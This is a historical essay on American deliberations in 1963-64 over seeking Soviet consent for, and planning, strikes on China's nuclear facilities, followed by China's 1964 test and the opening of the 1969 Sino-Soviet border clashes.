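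By 18 July Harriman had pressed the subject with both Khrushchev and the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, without success. In his *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* of that date, he proposed to stop pushing for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, which he had been using as one way to "hammer away at China." The Soviets kept dismissing the idea. He expected that if he persisted, they would bring up the Multilateral Force and American nuclear weapons in Europe, and he would have to retreat.

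He also thought Khrushchev wanted a test ban mainly because he was battling the Chinese for the leadership of international communism. Khrushchev could not get China to sign, so he would get as many other countries as possible to sign, leaving China "as the only nation refusing to cooperate." Fallout was an emotional subject in the poorer countries, where Moscow and Beijing were competing for support, and China would lose ground there if it stood alone against the treaty. The theory also explained why Khrushchev kept bringing up France, since if France signed, China would lose its only companion outside the treaty.

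Harriman's best evidence was a conversation the day before with Yuri Zhukov, the foreign editor of the Soviet party newspaper *Pravda*. Zhukov had told him in Washington the previous year that if the two superpowers agreed on a ban, world opinion would force China to join. Harriman now said he doubted it would. Zhukov replied that "all 130 countries" should be induced to sign, and that pressure from the underdeveloped countries, particularly in Africa, would then be extremely great.

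Zhukov, a newspaper editor, may have told Harriman what he thought an American envoy would like to hear. Harriman called his own theory "still too nebulous to accept," but within days he was calling it "crystal clear." In a later *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* he explained that the Soviets wanted pressure on China to appear to come from other countries, particularly the underdeveloped ones. They had therefore refused any wording in the treaty's withdrawal clause that would look like direct Soviet pressure on Beijing. This refusal is better evidence than Zhukov's remarks, because Soviet negotiators were bargaining over a text they would have to sign.

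Gromyko responded similarly on 22 July, when Harriman suggested adding a sentence to the treaty saying that the three governments hoped or expected all others to join. According to Harriman's *Telegram 274 from Moscow, July 23*, Gromyko agreed that the three should work together on other countries but doubted that the sentence would be useful.

Kennedy's advisers in Washington had also concluded that Khrushchev wanted the treaty. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with President Kennedy, July 18*, Bundy reported general agreement on this, which implied that the Russians would accept American terms if the Americans waited. The terms were three versions of the withdrawal clause. The clause was relevant to China because Kennedy had told Macmillan in June that a Chinese test would oblige the United States to resume testing. The negotiators initialed the treaty on 25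 July, and the three governments signed it on 5 August.

### The last meeting, 26 July

Harriman saw Khrushchev again the day after the initialing. Khrushchev was in a good mood and called Kennedy's June speech the best by any president since Roosevelt, but he was no more willing than before to talk about China. He rejected Harriman's suggestion that a nuclear China could threaten the Soviet Union and, according to Unredacted, would not admit he was worried about the Chinese program. He argued that people without nuclear weapons shouted loudest, and that the Chinese would become "more restrained" once they had them.

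On 11 September the State Department's intelligence chief, Thomas Hughes, sent Rusk a review of Khrushchev's private remarks that July, *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition of a Nuclear-Weapons Capability* (1963). Hughes drew on several conversations and did not always identify them, so some of the remarks may come from other meetings. Khrushchev said a Chinese bomb did not concern him at all, any more than British or French bombs worried anyone. He doubted that China would test within a year or two, and thought the press reports predicting it were mostly invention. He admitted that the Soviet Union had given China limited nuclear help before 1960. He was evasive when asked whether Chinese weapons might one day point at the Soviet Union. At one stage he claimed that a Chinese arsenal would ease the Soviet burden by strengthening the communist bloc, a claim Hughes dismissed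 as "mere bombast."

Khrushchev also suggested that if the Americans wanted a more moderate China, they should leave Taiwan, recognize the government in Beijing and let it into the United Nations before it had nuclear weapons. Kennedy could not have done any of this. Harriman's *Telegram 333 from Moscow, July 25* records that he had asked Gromyko that day to take back a letter about the treaty because the "China lobby," the Nationalists' supporters in American politics, would make it harder to find votes in the Senate.

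The claim that a bomb would sober the Chinese was close to what some American officials already believed. On 2 July Walt Rostow, then head of the State Department's Policy Planning Council, had written to Harriman that a small Chinese force would not work as "an umbrella for aggression," and that the wish to preserve that force might make China more cautious. Two days before the last meeting, American intelligence analysts finished a new estimate, the State Department's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963). They thought the Chinese program was more ambitious than they had previously believed, but they did not expect a first explosion, or even a limited arsenal, to change Chinese foreign policy much, though its tone would probably become more assertive.

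Neither Burr and Richelson nor Hughes reports that Khrushchev threatened to resist an American strike. By denying that there was a danger, he effectively refused to have the Soviet Union act. He did not say whether he would accept American action, and Washington could not treat his silence as consent.

### Why Khrushchev would not discuss it

Most of the evidence about Khrushchev's motives comes from what he said to Americans, whom he was very unlikely to tell about disputes in his own leadership. The study by Shen and Xia, which draws on Chinese archives, covers events only up to 1960. Burr and Richelson cite the historian Vladislav Zubok's work on the Sino-Soviet talks of July 1963, which bears on Khrushchev's position at home but does not cover his conversations with Harriman.

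He may have meant what he said about small arsenals. He had used the same argument in September 1959, when he told Henry Cabot Lodge, his escort on a tour of the United States, that one bomb did not make a great power, as France showed. The Soviet government repeated it publicly on 21 August 1963, asking how many more bombs the imperialists would aim at China in return if the Chinese overstrained their economy to make a few. Hughes thought that any genuine Soviet calm came from a belief that a serious Chinese missile force was a distant prospect. He also thought that Moscow was almost certainly strongly opposed to such a force, and suspected that the Soviets might privately dread it.

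Khrushchev wrongly assumed that China was years from a bomb. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency made a similar mistake in a report it gave Harriman for the Moscow talks. The report estimated that the Lanzhou enrichment plant had room for about 1,800 compressor stages, when weapon-grade uranium was thought to need 4,000. The plant was in fact six months from producing weapon-grade uranium. Because Khrushchev expected to have years, he could reasonably put off a decision that would mean a final break with China.

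Khrushchev's contest with Mao better explains the refusal even to talk. He could defend a test ban to other communist parties as a step toward peace that most of the world wanted, but he could hardly defend an understanding that let the United States bomb a communist country. Soviet negotiators had balked at a few words in a withdrawal clause because the wording might look like pressure on China, and agreeing to a raid would have been far worse. Khrushchev's joke about expulsion from the party shows that he knew how a rival could use American support against him.

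Deng's visit made this problem worse. Burr and Richelson suggest that the Chinese may have broken off their talks with the Soviets because Harriman was in Moscow, and they write that the quarrel with Beijing dismayed some Soviet leaders. In their view, Khrushchev would have found it politically untenable to discuss action against a fraternal socialist country at that moment. Mao joined a crowd of 5,000 at the Beijing airport to welcome the delegates home, and the crowd shouted "oppose capitulation," according to Taiwan Today.

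A leak would have given Mao proof of his allegations. The evidence that this worried Khrushchev is circumstantial, but he had reason to think that secrets could get out. On 15 July he told the American ambassador, Foy Kohler, that he had reliable information about a confidential recommendation Kohler had sent to Washington on blocking sales of steel pipe to the Soviet Union. He could hardly have been sure that the Americans would keep his own remarks about China secret. In August the Chinese government published the history of the 1957 nuclear agreement and its cancellation, and Moscow accused it of revealing defense secrets.

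France's refusal to join the test ban made the isolation of China incomplete, but it does little to explain why Khrushchev would not discuss Chinese nuclear plants in private. Burr and Richelson write that he could not agree to isolate Beijing while France held out, since China could point to an American ally that was also refusing. Gromyko called France "a special case" as a nuclear power. But Khrushchev had told Harriman at the outset that French adherence was not a condition for the treaty, and he signed without it. The Americans did try to win over the French. The published edition of Bromley Smith's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy* (1963) mentions a draft text that hinted at discussing nuclear information with France, which the American ambassador in Paris found worryingly vague.

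The Multilateral Force is also a weak explanation for the Soviet refusal in July, although Dobrynin had cited it in May and several American officials thought the United States would have to give it up to get Soviet help. In the long record of the 15 July meeting, Khrushchev talked at length about Germany but never mentioned the force. The force did get in the way of a nonproliferation agreement. Moscow was now telling the Chinese that it had refused them the bomb to keep one from West Germany, so, Hughes reasoned, it could not accept a special nuclear arrangement for the Germans without openly discriminating against China. But even if the Americans had dropped the force, Khrushchev would still have had to explain to other communists why he was helping them against Mao.

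Finally, Khrushchev may have expected the problem to go away on its own. Hughes believed that Moscow hoped for changes inside China, above all Mao's replacement through natural or other causes, and that Khrushchev regarded Chinese extremism as a passing phase. Hughes wrote that for Khrushchev to abandon that hope "would be tantamount to giving up his communist faith."

Hughes also thought the Soviets had already done almost everything they could short of drastic measures. They could cut off their remaining deliveries, the most important of which was oil, but trade had fallen so low that a boycott might bring them more blame than it was worth. He did not expect them to use force unless China became so bellicose, and its weapons so advanced, that it threatened the Soviet Union itself, and by then they would probably already have renounced the alliance. In the more distant future, he thought,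 they might accept or privately encourage limited American military action against China in Southeast Asia or the Taiwan Strait. Hughes was therefore telling Rusk that neither of Kennedy's requests had much chance in 1963, and that Soviet acquiescence would become more likely only as the Chinese threat grew.

American officials had expected Khrushchev to be more worried. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, quote Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, who reasoned that if a nuclear China attacked an American ally, Moscow would have to choose between watching the United States knock China "into a cocked hat" and coming to its defense. His reasoning is sound and may explain why the Soviets stopped helping the Chinese program. But Kent was describing a future danger, and any deal with Washington would have hurt Khrushchev immediately.

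### China's charge of collusion

The Chinese government already suspected a deal. It had protested to Moscow three times, in September and October 1962 and on 6 June 1963, about Soviet discussions with Rusk on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. On 22 July, while the test ban negotiators were still at work, the official New China News Agency accused the United States of exploiting the Sino-Soviet quarrel to win Soviet support for keeping China from becoming a nuclear power, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *China Claims Split Is Helping U.S*. A week earlier, Kennedy had instructed Harriman to seek much the same kind of support.

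China then attacked the treaty. On 7 August its ambassador in Warsaw, Wang Bingnan, met his American counterpart for more than three and a half hours in one of the regular meetings the two countries held in place of diplomatic relations. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963), he called the treaty a "dirty fraud." He argued that it let the United States go on making nuclear weapons and testing them underground while restricting countries that had none and needed protection from American threats. He proposed a nuclear-free zone in Asia and the Pacific that would include China, the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan, along with the withdrawal of American bases and nuclear weapons from the areas around China. Such a zone would in principle have ruled out a Chinese bomb, but Wang must have known that Washington would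 not accept those terms.

On 15 August Beijing made the accusation in full in a government statement. It said that Moscow had first tried to subdue China by ending its aid, then put forward "all sorts of untenable arguments" to make China give up, and finally "ganged up with the imperialist bandits." The State Department denied the charge the same day. NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge* reports that a spokesman called the treaty "international co-operation for peace and not collusion against anyone" and said that Washington and Moscow had no specific agreement on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. *Pravda* accused the Chinese leaders of stabbing world communism in the back.

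The spokesman was right that there was no agreement, certainly none to attack China. But his claim that the treaty was directed against nobody was misleading. Kennedy had privately described it as a means of pressure against the Chinese bomb, Harriman had concluded that Moscow wanted it in order to isolate China, and Hughes reported in September that the Soviets were using it for that purpose. The Chinese overestimated how far the two powers had cooperated, but they were largely right about what each wanted from the treaty.

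The treaty did not slow the Chinese program. Harriman had told Khrushchev that the United States believed no country could acquire a nuclear capability without testing in the atmosphere. On that view, the ban could help restrain governments that signed it, but China did not sign. China tested in the atmosphere in October 1964 and, by Burr and Montford's count, 22 more times by 1980.

### What Kennedy was asking for

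Historians disagree about what Kennedy meant by "action" in his cable. Gordon Chang, who in 1988 was the first to document publicly that Kennedy considered force, takes it to mean joint political steps and, if necessary, military ones. Burr and Richelson think that documents declassified later support Chang's picture of a militant president over Bundy's view that the matter was just talk. Lawrence Freedman argues that Kennedy had no specific idea in mind and was not really pressing for a military strike.

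The wording of the cable supports Chang on one point. The American action that Khrushchev would have to "accept" must have been something that could draw the Soviet Union into a conflict, such as a blockade, sabotage or an air strike. Washington was already broadcasting propaganda, lobbying other governments and refusing to trade with China, and did not need his acceptance for any of these. The first half of the request is vaguer and suits Turner's milder reading, in which Washington would work on France while Moscow worked on China.

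Freedman is right, however, that the cable contains no plan. Kennedy asked Harriman to explore Khrushchev's thinking, which he could have done without having decided to act. Khrushchev's refusal meant that Kennedy did not have to decide, so the July records cannot show what he would have done with a favorable answer.

The events that followed are harder to reconcile with Bundy's account. Harriman's report of the last meeting reached Washington on 27 July. Four days later William Bundy, a senior Pentagon official and McGeorge Bundy's brother, asked the Joint Chiefs to draw up a contingency plan for a conventional attack on the Chinese nuclear plants.

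## Planning without Moscow, and China's test, August 1963 to October 1964

On 31 July 1963 William Bundy asked for a plan to attack China's nuclear plants, the earliest such request known. According to Burr and Richelson, he wanted the attack to cause the "severest impact and delay" to the Chinese program. They presume that Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, had approved the request, and they think Kennedy may have been behind it. At a press conference the next day Kennedy spoke of a "menacing situation" and said he wanted to take steps to make a fully nuclear China less likely. Negotiators had initialed the test ban treaty a week earlier, so he may have been referring only to that.

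The chiefs took four and a half months to answer. Burr writes that Maxwell Taylor, their chairman, was dissatisfied in early November with an air plan drawn up by the staff. In mid-December the chiefs finished a plan for an air attack that would badly damage the plants and set the program back. It needed so many sorties that they also proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same targets. Such an attack would have been the first use of nuclear weapons since 1945, against a country that had none. Burr and Richelson have no doubt that civilian officials ignored the proposal.

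Taylor also looked for a smaller option. In November he gave the other chiefs a paper on how to "prevent or delay" the Chinese program. The agenda listed it as "Unconventional Warfare Program BRAVO," which suggests guerrillas or saboteurs. On 13 December William Bundy wrote that he was not sure anything was "really feasible" and suggested handing the question to the Special Group, the committee that oversaw CIA covert operations. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, passed the question to McCone the same day.

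When Burr wrote in 2014, the plans themselves had not come to light, and historians knew of them only from covering memoranda and footnotes. McGeorge Bundy was wrong to say later that there had been no serious planning. Military staffs draw up many plans that no one intends to use, but officers worked on these for months on the order of a senior civilian.

### Chiang Ching-kuo's offer

Moscow had refused to help, but the Nationalist government on Taiwan was eager to. In September 1963 McCone brought Chiang Ching-kuo to Washington. Chiang Ching-kuo ran the security services of his father, the Nationalist president Chiang Kai-shek. The Nationalists still hoped to reconquer the mainland, and a Chinese bomb would probably have ended that hope.

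On 10 September Chiang and CIA officials discussed airborne raids on the nuclear plants. Chiang also asked McGeorge Bundy for "transportation and technical assistance" for a commando operation. Bundy said the United States was "very interested" in anything that might delay China's nuclear growth, but that such measures needed "most careful study." He did not want to sponsor an invasion. He doubted that the Nationalists could seize territory, and he feared that an attempt would start a major war or push Beijing back toward Moscow.

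Kennedy asked harder questions when he saw Chiang the next day, including whether aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou, in Inner Mongolia, without the Chinese shooting them down. Chiang replied that CIA officials had called the operation feasible the day before. Kennedy said he wanted better intelligence about conditions on the mainland and no repeat of the Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 landing of CIA-trained exiles in Cuba, which he described as "based more on hope than on realistic appraisals." A few days later McCone and Chiang agreed to set up a joint group to study raids on the nuclear sites by Nationalist teams. The leaders of both governments would have to approve any operation. Burr and Richelson found no details of what the group did.

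Taiwan's participation would have made a wider war more likely, because Chiang's government could return to the mainland only if the United States fought China. The Soviet consent Kennedy had sought in July would have reduced that risk.

That autumn the Americans had a Nationalist pilot try to fly a U-2 spy plane with an infrared camera over Baotou, where they believed China had built a plutonium reactor. They wanted to know whether the reactor was running, because they would not attack a "hot" one. The flight failed. The CIA continued to study sabotage teams until at least the beginning of 1964.

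Some of the pressure for action was public. The columnist Stewart Alsop wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that Kennedy and his inner circle had agreed in principle to stop China by whatever means, and that a "few rather small bangs" would do it. Chester Bowles, the ambassador to India, also urged action, probably because he feared that India would build a bomb in reply. India had lost a border war to China in 1962, which gave it a strong reason to want a bomb once China had one. Burr and Richelson explain Bowles's worry by this war but mistakenly say it was "with Pakistan"; The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) correctly says it was with China.

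Kennedy also kept talking to the Soviets about a treaty. On 10 October he discussed a nonproliferation agreement with Gromyko, who said only that it would make China's position "more difficult and delicate." When Kennedy asked when China would have the bomb, Gromyko said he did not know and added that the Soviet Union "did not give anything to the Chinese," which was untrue. No one has found evidence that Kennedy asked Gromyko about using force.

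### Robert Johnson and the cautious China

For two years senior officials had called a Chinese bomb intolerable without commissioning a full study of what China could do with it. Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's Policy Planning Council, finally wrote that study. He finished a draft of more than 200 pages in June 1963 and a version half as long on 15 October, after consulting officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies.

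Johnson argued that American bombers and missiles could reach all of China, while for many years China would be able to reach only its neighbors and the American bases among them. A Chinese leader considering a major attack would therefore have to expect an American strike on his forces, nuclear or conventional. Johnson thought it "exceedingly unlikely" that China would use nuclear weapons first unless the mainland itself was under serious attack. He wrote that China wanted the bomb mainly to deter such an attack and that its military policy was already prudent, so having the bomb gave it no good reason to take more risks.

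He was more worried about politics. Chinese leaders might think that a test would frighten their neighbors into accommodating them, and they might probe a little harder with limited military pressure. He recommended reassuring Asian allies, keeping enough conventional forces nearby to answer Chinese probes, and reacting calmly to the test. He warned that if Washington instead relied more on nuclear weapons, friendly governments would be more likely to come to terms with Beijing.

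Dean Rusk liked the paper when he discussed it with senior officials in mid-October. A few weeks later an interagency group discussed it along with the problem of "how to strangle the baby in the cradle." Robert Komer, who handled Asian affairs on the National Security Council staff, told McGeorge Bundy that if China was going to be "basically cautious" there was less incentive to attack its plants. Kennedy probably never saw any version. Robert Johnson was already working on a second study, on direct action against the plants, when Kennedy was assassinated on 22 November and Lyndon Johnson became president.

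### Four ways to strike, and what they would buy

Robert Johnson finished the second study, *The Bases for Direct Action Against Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities* (1964), on 14 April. It was still classified when Burr and Richelson wrote about it, so they reconstructed it from summaries, but the full text is now public. Johnson considered four methods of attack.

An American air attack was the most effective option. Johnson assumed that American aircraft could put the known plants out of action without nuclear weapons. Destroying the plants so thoroughly that China would have to start again almost from nothing would take a "relatively heavy" attack, and he did not know how much a smaller one would achieve. Bombing by the Nationalists would fail because they lacked suitable aircraft, and if the United States supplied them, no one would believe its denials of involvement. Sabotage by agents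 already in China was impossible because none were available.

The remaining option was to parachute in a Nationalist team. Officials thought that a hundred men might briefly overwhelm the guards at one plant and do some damage before the Chinese killed them. Johnson noted that Nationalist landing teams usually went on missions that almost no one survived. But such a team could only break key parts of a plant, and the Chinese would then strengthen the guard at the other plants, so several teams would have to strike at once.

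Even a successful attack would stop the program for "perhaps four to five" years. China could rebuild the plants, probably underground and with stronger air defenses. A longer delay would require destroying the laboratories and probably killing the scientists. Photographs could not show which buildings were laboratories, and Johnson thought such an attack would be even harder to defend politically than one on the plants. He asked what the United States would do with the years it gained, and his only suggestions were to strengthen the non-communist governments of Asia and put China on the political defensive.

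Johnson also had little confidence in the list of targets. Analysts knew of a reactor at Baotou and an "incomplete" plant at Lanzhou, and suspected two other areas. He therefore asked how people would react to a "half-finished U.S. effort" if China tested a bomb after the attack.

Most of the paper is about how the United States could justify an attack. Washington was then telling Asian governments that a Chinese bomb would matter little, and it could hardly go to war over something it had called unimportant. Beijing would describe the attack as a white nation's effort to keep nonwhite countries militarily inferior. In a paper of 1 June, Johnson wrote that an attack would have one large advantage despite these problems, because without a Chinese bomb, India and perhaps Japan would lose their immediate reason to build their own.

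Johnson thought an attack would be easiest to defend as part of the answer to open Chinese aggression, such as an invasion of India or Taiwan or a general offensive in Korea. These were also the actions China was least likely to take. He did not count Chinese support for guerrillas in Southeast Asia as open aggression, and he advised against adding the nuclear plants to any bombing of North Vietnam.

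He also asked whether international agreements could supply the justification. The nuclear powers might agree not to spread the weapons and to stop making material for them, and then punish a country that went ahead. Johnson saw several obstacles. France would probably not join, and without France the Soviet Union probably would not either. None of the proposed agreements provided for sanctions. Even if governments agreed on economic sanctions, "a very wide logical, legal and political gap" would remain between those and an American air raid on a country that had signed nothing. China would probably have tested by the time the agreements existed, and other governments would then regard it, like France, as a nuclear power.

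Johnson's discussion of Moscow is the part of his analysis most relevant to Kennedy's question of July 1963. He thought the Soviet Union would protest loudly at a conventional attack confined to the Chinese plants, but was very unlikely to retaliate against American forces. He also thought the United States should not act without "quite clear indications that the Soviets would stand aside," and that Moscow was very unlikely to give them, because an American attack would put it in a difficult position among communist parties. So Moscow might have been willing to tolerate an attack without Washington being able to learn this in time to rely on it.

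Johnson did not seriously examine joint action. At the outset he ruled out any attack that was "simply a power play" by the United States, alone or with the Soviet Union, as too politically damaging. That judgment is defensible, but he assumed it without argument. Soviet participation would have changed several of his other conclusions, including those on the risk of escalation and the difficulty of finding the targets.

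He thought an attack was possible, but his main conclusion was that a Chinese nuclear capability did not matter enough to justify steps that carried "great political costs or high military risks." Someone who thought a Chinese bomb was more dangerous than he did could accept all his facts about the four methods and still favor bombing.

### Bundy, Rathjens and the case for a Chinese bomb

McGeorge Bundy did think it more dangerous. In February 1964, he wrote on a memorandum from Komer about preventive action that he was for it. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered '64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* treats the note as support for a strike, while Burr and Richelson say he may only have wanted more analysis. At a White House staff meeting on 20 April, Bundy and his aide Michael Forrestal complained that a summary of Johnson's first study "defused the issue too much," because a Chinese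 bomb would have "far greater political consequences" than the planners allowed. Rusk nevertheless sent President Johnson a short summary on 1 May that advised against military action except possibly as part of a general response to major Chinese aggression.

Bundy had allies in the Pentagon's Office of International Security Affairs. In a paper dated 7 October 1964, which Burr published, the office's staff predicted that by 1980 the United States would have to reckon with 100 million American deaths in any serious conflict with China. They assumed that Chinese nuclear forces would grow very fast, but China built a small missile force for deterrence.

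George Rathjens of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency made a more careful criticism in *Destruction of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, written in December 1964 for a presidential committee on proliferation. He objected to Johnson's comparison of total strength, arguing that nuclear weapons let a weak country do unacceptable damage to a strong one at modest cost, and that American leaders would probably care more about losing their two or three largest cities than Chinese leaders would about losing theirs. He thought a small Chinese force might also make the United States reluctant to use tactical nuclear weapons in Asia, though he admitted that supporting papers had argued "somewhat convincingly" for discounting this.

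Rathjens also thought Johnson had given far too little weight to the effect of a strike on other countries that were considering a bomb. This is fair criticism of the April study, though Johnson had named India and Japan in June. Rathjens concluded that direct action, or at least the idea of exploring it with the Soviet Union, might warrant further study. He also noted, beside Johnson's remarks on how hard the plants would be to find, that Soviet cooperation might help.

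Johnson forecast the next decade better, and even Rathjens expected China to need more than ten years to threaten the United States seriously. Rathjens had the stronger argument about the longer term, since a larger American arsenal would not protect an American city from a single missile that got through. But a raid that set China back four or five years would only have postponed that danger, and Rathjens did not explain how to do more than that.

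In an October 1963 paper, Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a Soviet specialist in the State Department's intelligence bureau, argued that the United States should prolong the Sino-Soviet quarrel by helping the weaker side. He thought a modest Chinese nuclear force could deter Soviet military pressure without threatening the United States. He also wanted quiet, direct contact with Beijing, and enough American help to keep Moscow from forcing the Chinese back into line. If he was right, a joint strike would have been a mistake even if Khrushchev had offered one, because it would have weakened China against the stronger of America's two opponents. The idea appealed to some of the department's China experts, but Burr and Richelson could not tell whether it influenced policymakers.

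### The decision of September 1964

By September Lyndon Johnson was campaigning for election as the candidate of peace against Barry Goldwater, a Republican senator with a reputation for recklessness about nuclear weapons. On 4 September William Bundy, who had moved to the State Department, suggested that Rusk might hint in a speech at preventive action against the Chinese plants. Robert Johnson objected that a hint would give China time to prepare and an excuse to build the bomb.

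On 15 September Rusk, McNamara, McCone and McGeorge Bundy met at the State Department. They agreed it was better to let China test than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action." If the United States found itself fighting China for some other reason, it could consider attacking the plants. They still saw possibilities for joint action with Moscow, such as warning China not to test or even agreeing "to cooperate in preventive military action." Rusk was to speak to Dobrynin soon, and a U-2 was to photograph the test site again. President Johnson approved all this the same day.

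The words "unprovoked" and "unilateral" still allowed for an attack during a war with China or by agreement with the Soviet Union. The first was a real enough possibility that McNamara told the Joint Chiefs in November that the plants would be worth attacking if the United States began heavy bombing of North Vietnam. When President Johnson escalated the war in 1965, he avoided anything that might bring China in.

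The second depended on Dobrynin. Rusk's calendar shows two appointments with him in the following two weeks, but no American record shows that they discussed China. On 25 September Bundy proposed to Dobrynin, as he had sixteen months earlier, a "private and serious" talk about the Chinese problem. He may have thought the moment favorable, because on 15 September Khrushchev had responded to Mao's claims on Soviet territory by threatening to defend the border with "up-to-date weapons of annihilation."

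Dobrynin was franker than in 1963. He admitted that the split was deep and blamed it on Mao's "personal megalomania." But he took a Chinese nuclear capability for granted, saying that Chinese weapons had "no importance against the Soviet Union or against the U.S." and that the psychological effect of a test in Asia did not matter to his government. In May 1963 he had changed the subject by complaining about the Multilateral Force, but Burr and Richelson do not report that he did so this time. If the force had been the real obstacle to a deal over China, he had a good opportunity to bring it up.

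By then it was also late for a deal. Dobrynin had told Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador in Moscow, on 11 September that China could test at any time. A joint warning might still have been possible, but two rival air forces could hardly have planned a raid together in a few weeks. President Johnson had already rejected a strike without Moscow, so Dobrynin's answer only ruled out a joint one, though Burr and Richelson think it settled the argument over direct action. The election probably mattered too, though Johnson still let Bundy ask. When Richard Helms, the CIA's chief of covert operations, suggested action against the plants that month, White House staff told him to keep quiet.

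### The test

On 29 September the State Department announced that China might soon explode a bomb. Officials wanted to make the test less of a surprise and to show China's neighbors that Washington was watching. On 16 October China exploded the bomb at Lop Nur, within days of Khrushchev's fall from power in Moscow. The Chinese government declared that it had acted to break the superpowers' monopoly, that it would never use nuclear weapons first, and that every country should give them up.

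President Johnson played down the test and repeated American promises to defend Asian allies. There was no panic in Asia, and some people took pride in an Asian achievement. Rusk was disappointed that governments did not condemn China more strongly. The reaction was severe only on Taiwan. Chiang Kai-shek had not believed the estimates of an early test, and he now demanded an attack on the plants before China could deliver its weapons. Washington offered him reassurance.

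Aircraft from Yokota in Japan flew more than thirty sorties to collect debris from the radioactive cloud. On 20 October Glenn Seaborg told the cabinet that, "to our surprise," the device had contained uranium-235. Two weeks later the State Department's intelligence staff still could not say where China had got the uranium, because they did not believe that the Lanzhou plant had been running long enough to produce it.

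### What a strike would have hit

The error went back at least to the summer of 1963, when analysts finished the special estimate that the State Department has since published. They had photographs of a heavily guarded installation at Baotou, and they concluded that it held a small air-cooled reactor of about 30 megawatts, similar to those in which Britain and France made their first plutonium. They expected the reactor to produce enough material for one or two crude bombs a year, and they expected a first test in early 1964 or, more probably, in late 1964 or 1965.

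They recognized Lanzhou as an enrichment plant but thought that its main building was less than half the size needed for weapon-grade uranium. It also seemed short of electricity, because they could see only two of about 38 transformers in place. They concluded that it could not produce weapon-grade uranium before 1966 and would more likely do so in 1968 or 1969, but it did so in January 1964.

| Site | American view, 1963–64 | What was there |
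|---|---|---|
| Baotou | A plutonium reactor, the probable source of the first bomb | A fuel plant that made uranium tetrafluoride |
| Lanzhou | An unfinished enrichment plant | The source of the uranium for the first bomb |
| Jiuquan | A reactor site, found only in 1964 | An unfinished reactor, a uranium hexafluoride plant and the workshop for bomb cores |
| Lop Nur | A suspected site; a test site from August 1964 | The test site |

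A raid on Baotou alone, the kind of operation Kennedy had questioned, would have been the worst choice. The commandos would have found no reactor. Losing the plant might eventually have reduced Lanzhou's uranium supply, but China had other sources at first. A research institute near Beijing had made about ten tons of hexafluoride, the gas that Lanzhou enriched, and the Jiuquan plant began making more in November 1963. China could probably still have tested in 1964. Washington would have believed it had stopped the Chinese bomb, and then faced the embarrassment Robert Johnson had described.

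A raid on Lanzhou could have worked. The plant was China's only source of bomb material until the Jiuquan reactor started in October 1966. Destroying it before January 1964 would have left China no uranium for a core, and a raid even a few weeks later might have left too little. But the chiefs finished their plan in mid-December, about a month before Lanzhou produced its first weapon-grade uranium, and analysts saw no need to hurry because they thought the plant was years from completion. Lanzhou was on the American target list, so a full air attack would have hit it even though the planners did not know it was close to production.

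By the spring of 1964, workers at Jiuquan had begun making the bomb's core, so an attack on Lanzhou could no longer have prevented the test. It could only have limited the number of later bombs. Stopping the first one would have required an attack on Jiuquan, where the Chinese assembled the device in August. In April, Robert Johnson did not list Jiuquan among the known targets, though it may have been one of his two suspected areas.

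Lop Nur was the least useful target, because an attack would have destroyed a 340-foot tower and some bunkers, which China could have rebuilt much more quickly than an enrichment plant. The Los Angeles Times reports that the CIA planned covert action against Lop Nur, but the raids that Burr and Richelson trace were aimed at the production plants. A satellite photographed the area in December 1961, but no one then recognized it as a test site. Analysts firmly identified it only in late August 1964, from photographs that showed a tower and places for instruments.

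The best strike might have delayed China's bomb by about four years. The American analysts calculated that it would take 21 to 24 months for a new reactor to produce enough plutonium and for engineers to turn it into a device. Counting from October 1966, China would have had a plutonium bomb in the second half of 1968. The four-year delay is close to Johnson's estimate, but it is an upper limit if Jiuquan had survived, because with Lanzhou gone the Chinese would have hurried the reactor they had earlier suspended. If the attackers had hit Jiuquan too, the delay might have been longer, since China had equipped Lanzhou largely with Soviet machinery, which Moscow was no longer selling.

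Some reports and analysts were more accurate than the official estimates. Chiang Kai-shek's intelligence service reported in 1963 that Lanzhou was active, but Washington apparently did not believe it. Two American nuclear advisers, the brothers Albert and Richard Latter, told the CIA that it was wrong to assume a plutonium bomb. Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department, expected a test soon because he doubted that the Chinese would build a tower at Lop Nur without a bomb to put on it. He also had agents' reports that Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, had told the leader of Mali that there would be a test in October. The official estimate of 26 August 1964 still put the test after the end of the year, because the analysts could not see where China would get the plutonium. On 15 October, the day before the explosion, CIA scientists predicted a test within six to eight months.

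The Soviet government knew more than any of them. Its engineers had worked on both Lanzhou and Jiuquan and could have told the Americans which plant to worry about. Soviet cooperation would have supplied a target list as well as political cover. Washington had to find out for itself, and in December 1964 infrared photographs from a U-2 confirmed that Lanzhou was running.

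## Moscow asks Washington about a strike on China, 1969 to 1973

Less than five years after the Chinese test, a Soviet official asked an American official a question much like Kennedy's. By then Chinese and Soviet soldiers had been killing each other on their border for months. The United States and the Soviet Union had also signed the 1968 Nonproliferation Treaty, which did nothing about China because China already had the bomb.

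### The fighting on the border

China and the Soviet Union both claimed small, uninhabited islands in the Ussuri River, their border under an 1860 treaty. After the first Chinese deaths, in a skirmish in January 1968, the Chinese Communist Party's military commission ordered regional commanders to plan a "bitter lesson" for the Soviets, according to *Restoring Chaos to History* (Lüthi, 2012). On the night of 1 March 1969 about 300 Chinese soldiers hid in foxholes on Zhenbao Island. The next morning a smaller party marched toward it across the ice in plain sight. When Soviet guards came to order them off, the front row of marchers stepped aside and the row behind opened fire. More than 31 Soviet soldiers died.

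Soviet forces struck back on 15 March with tanks, about 10,000 artillery rounds and a new rocket launcher. Lüthi counts at least 91 Soviet and 30 Chinese dead in the two battles.

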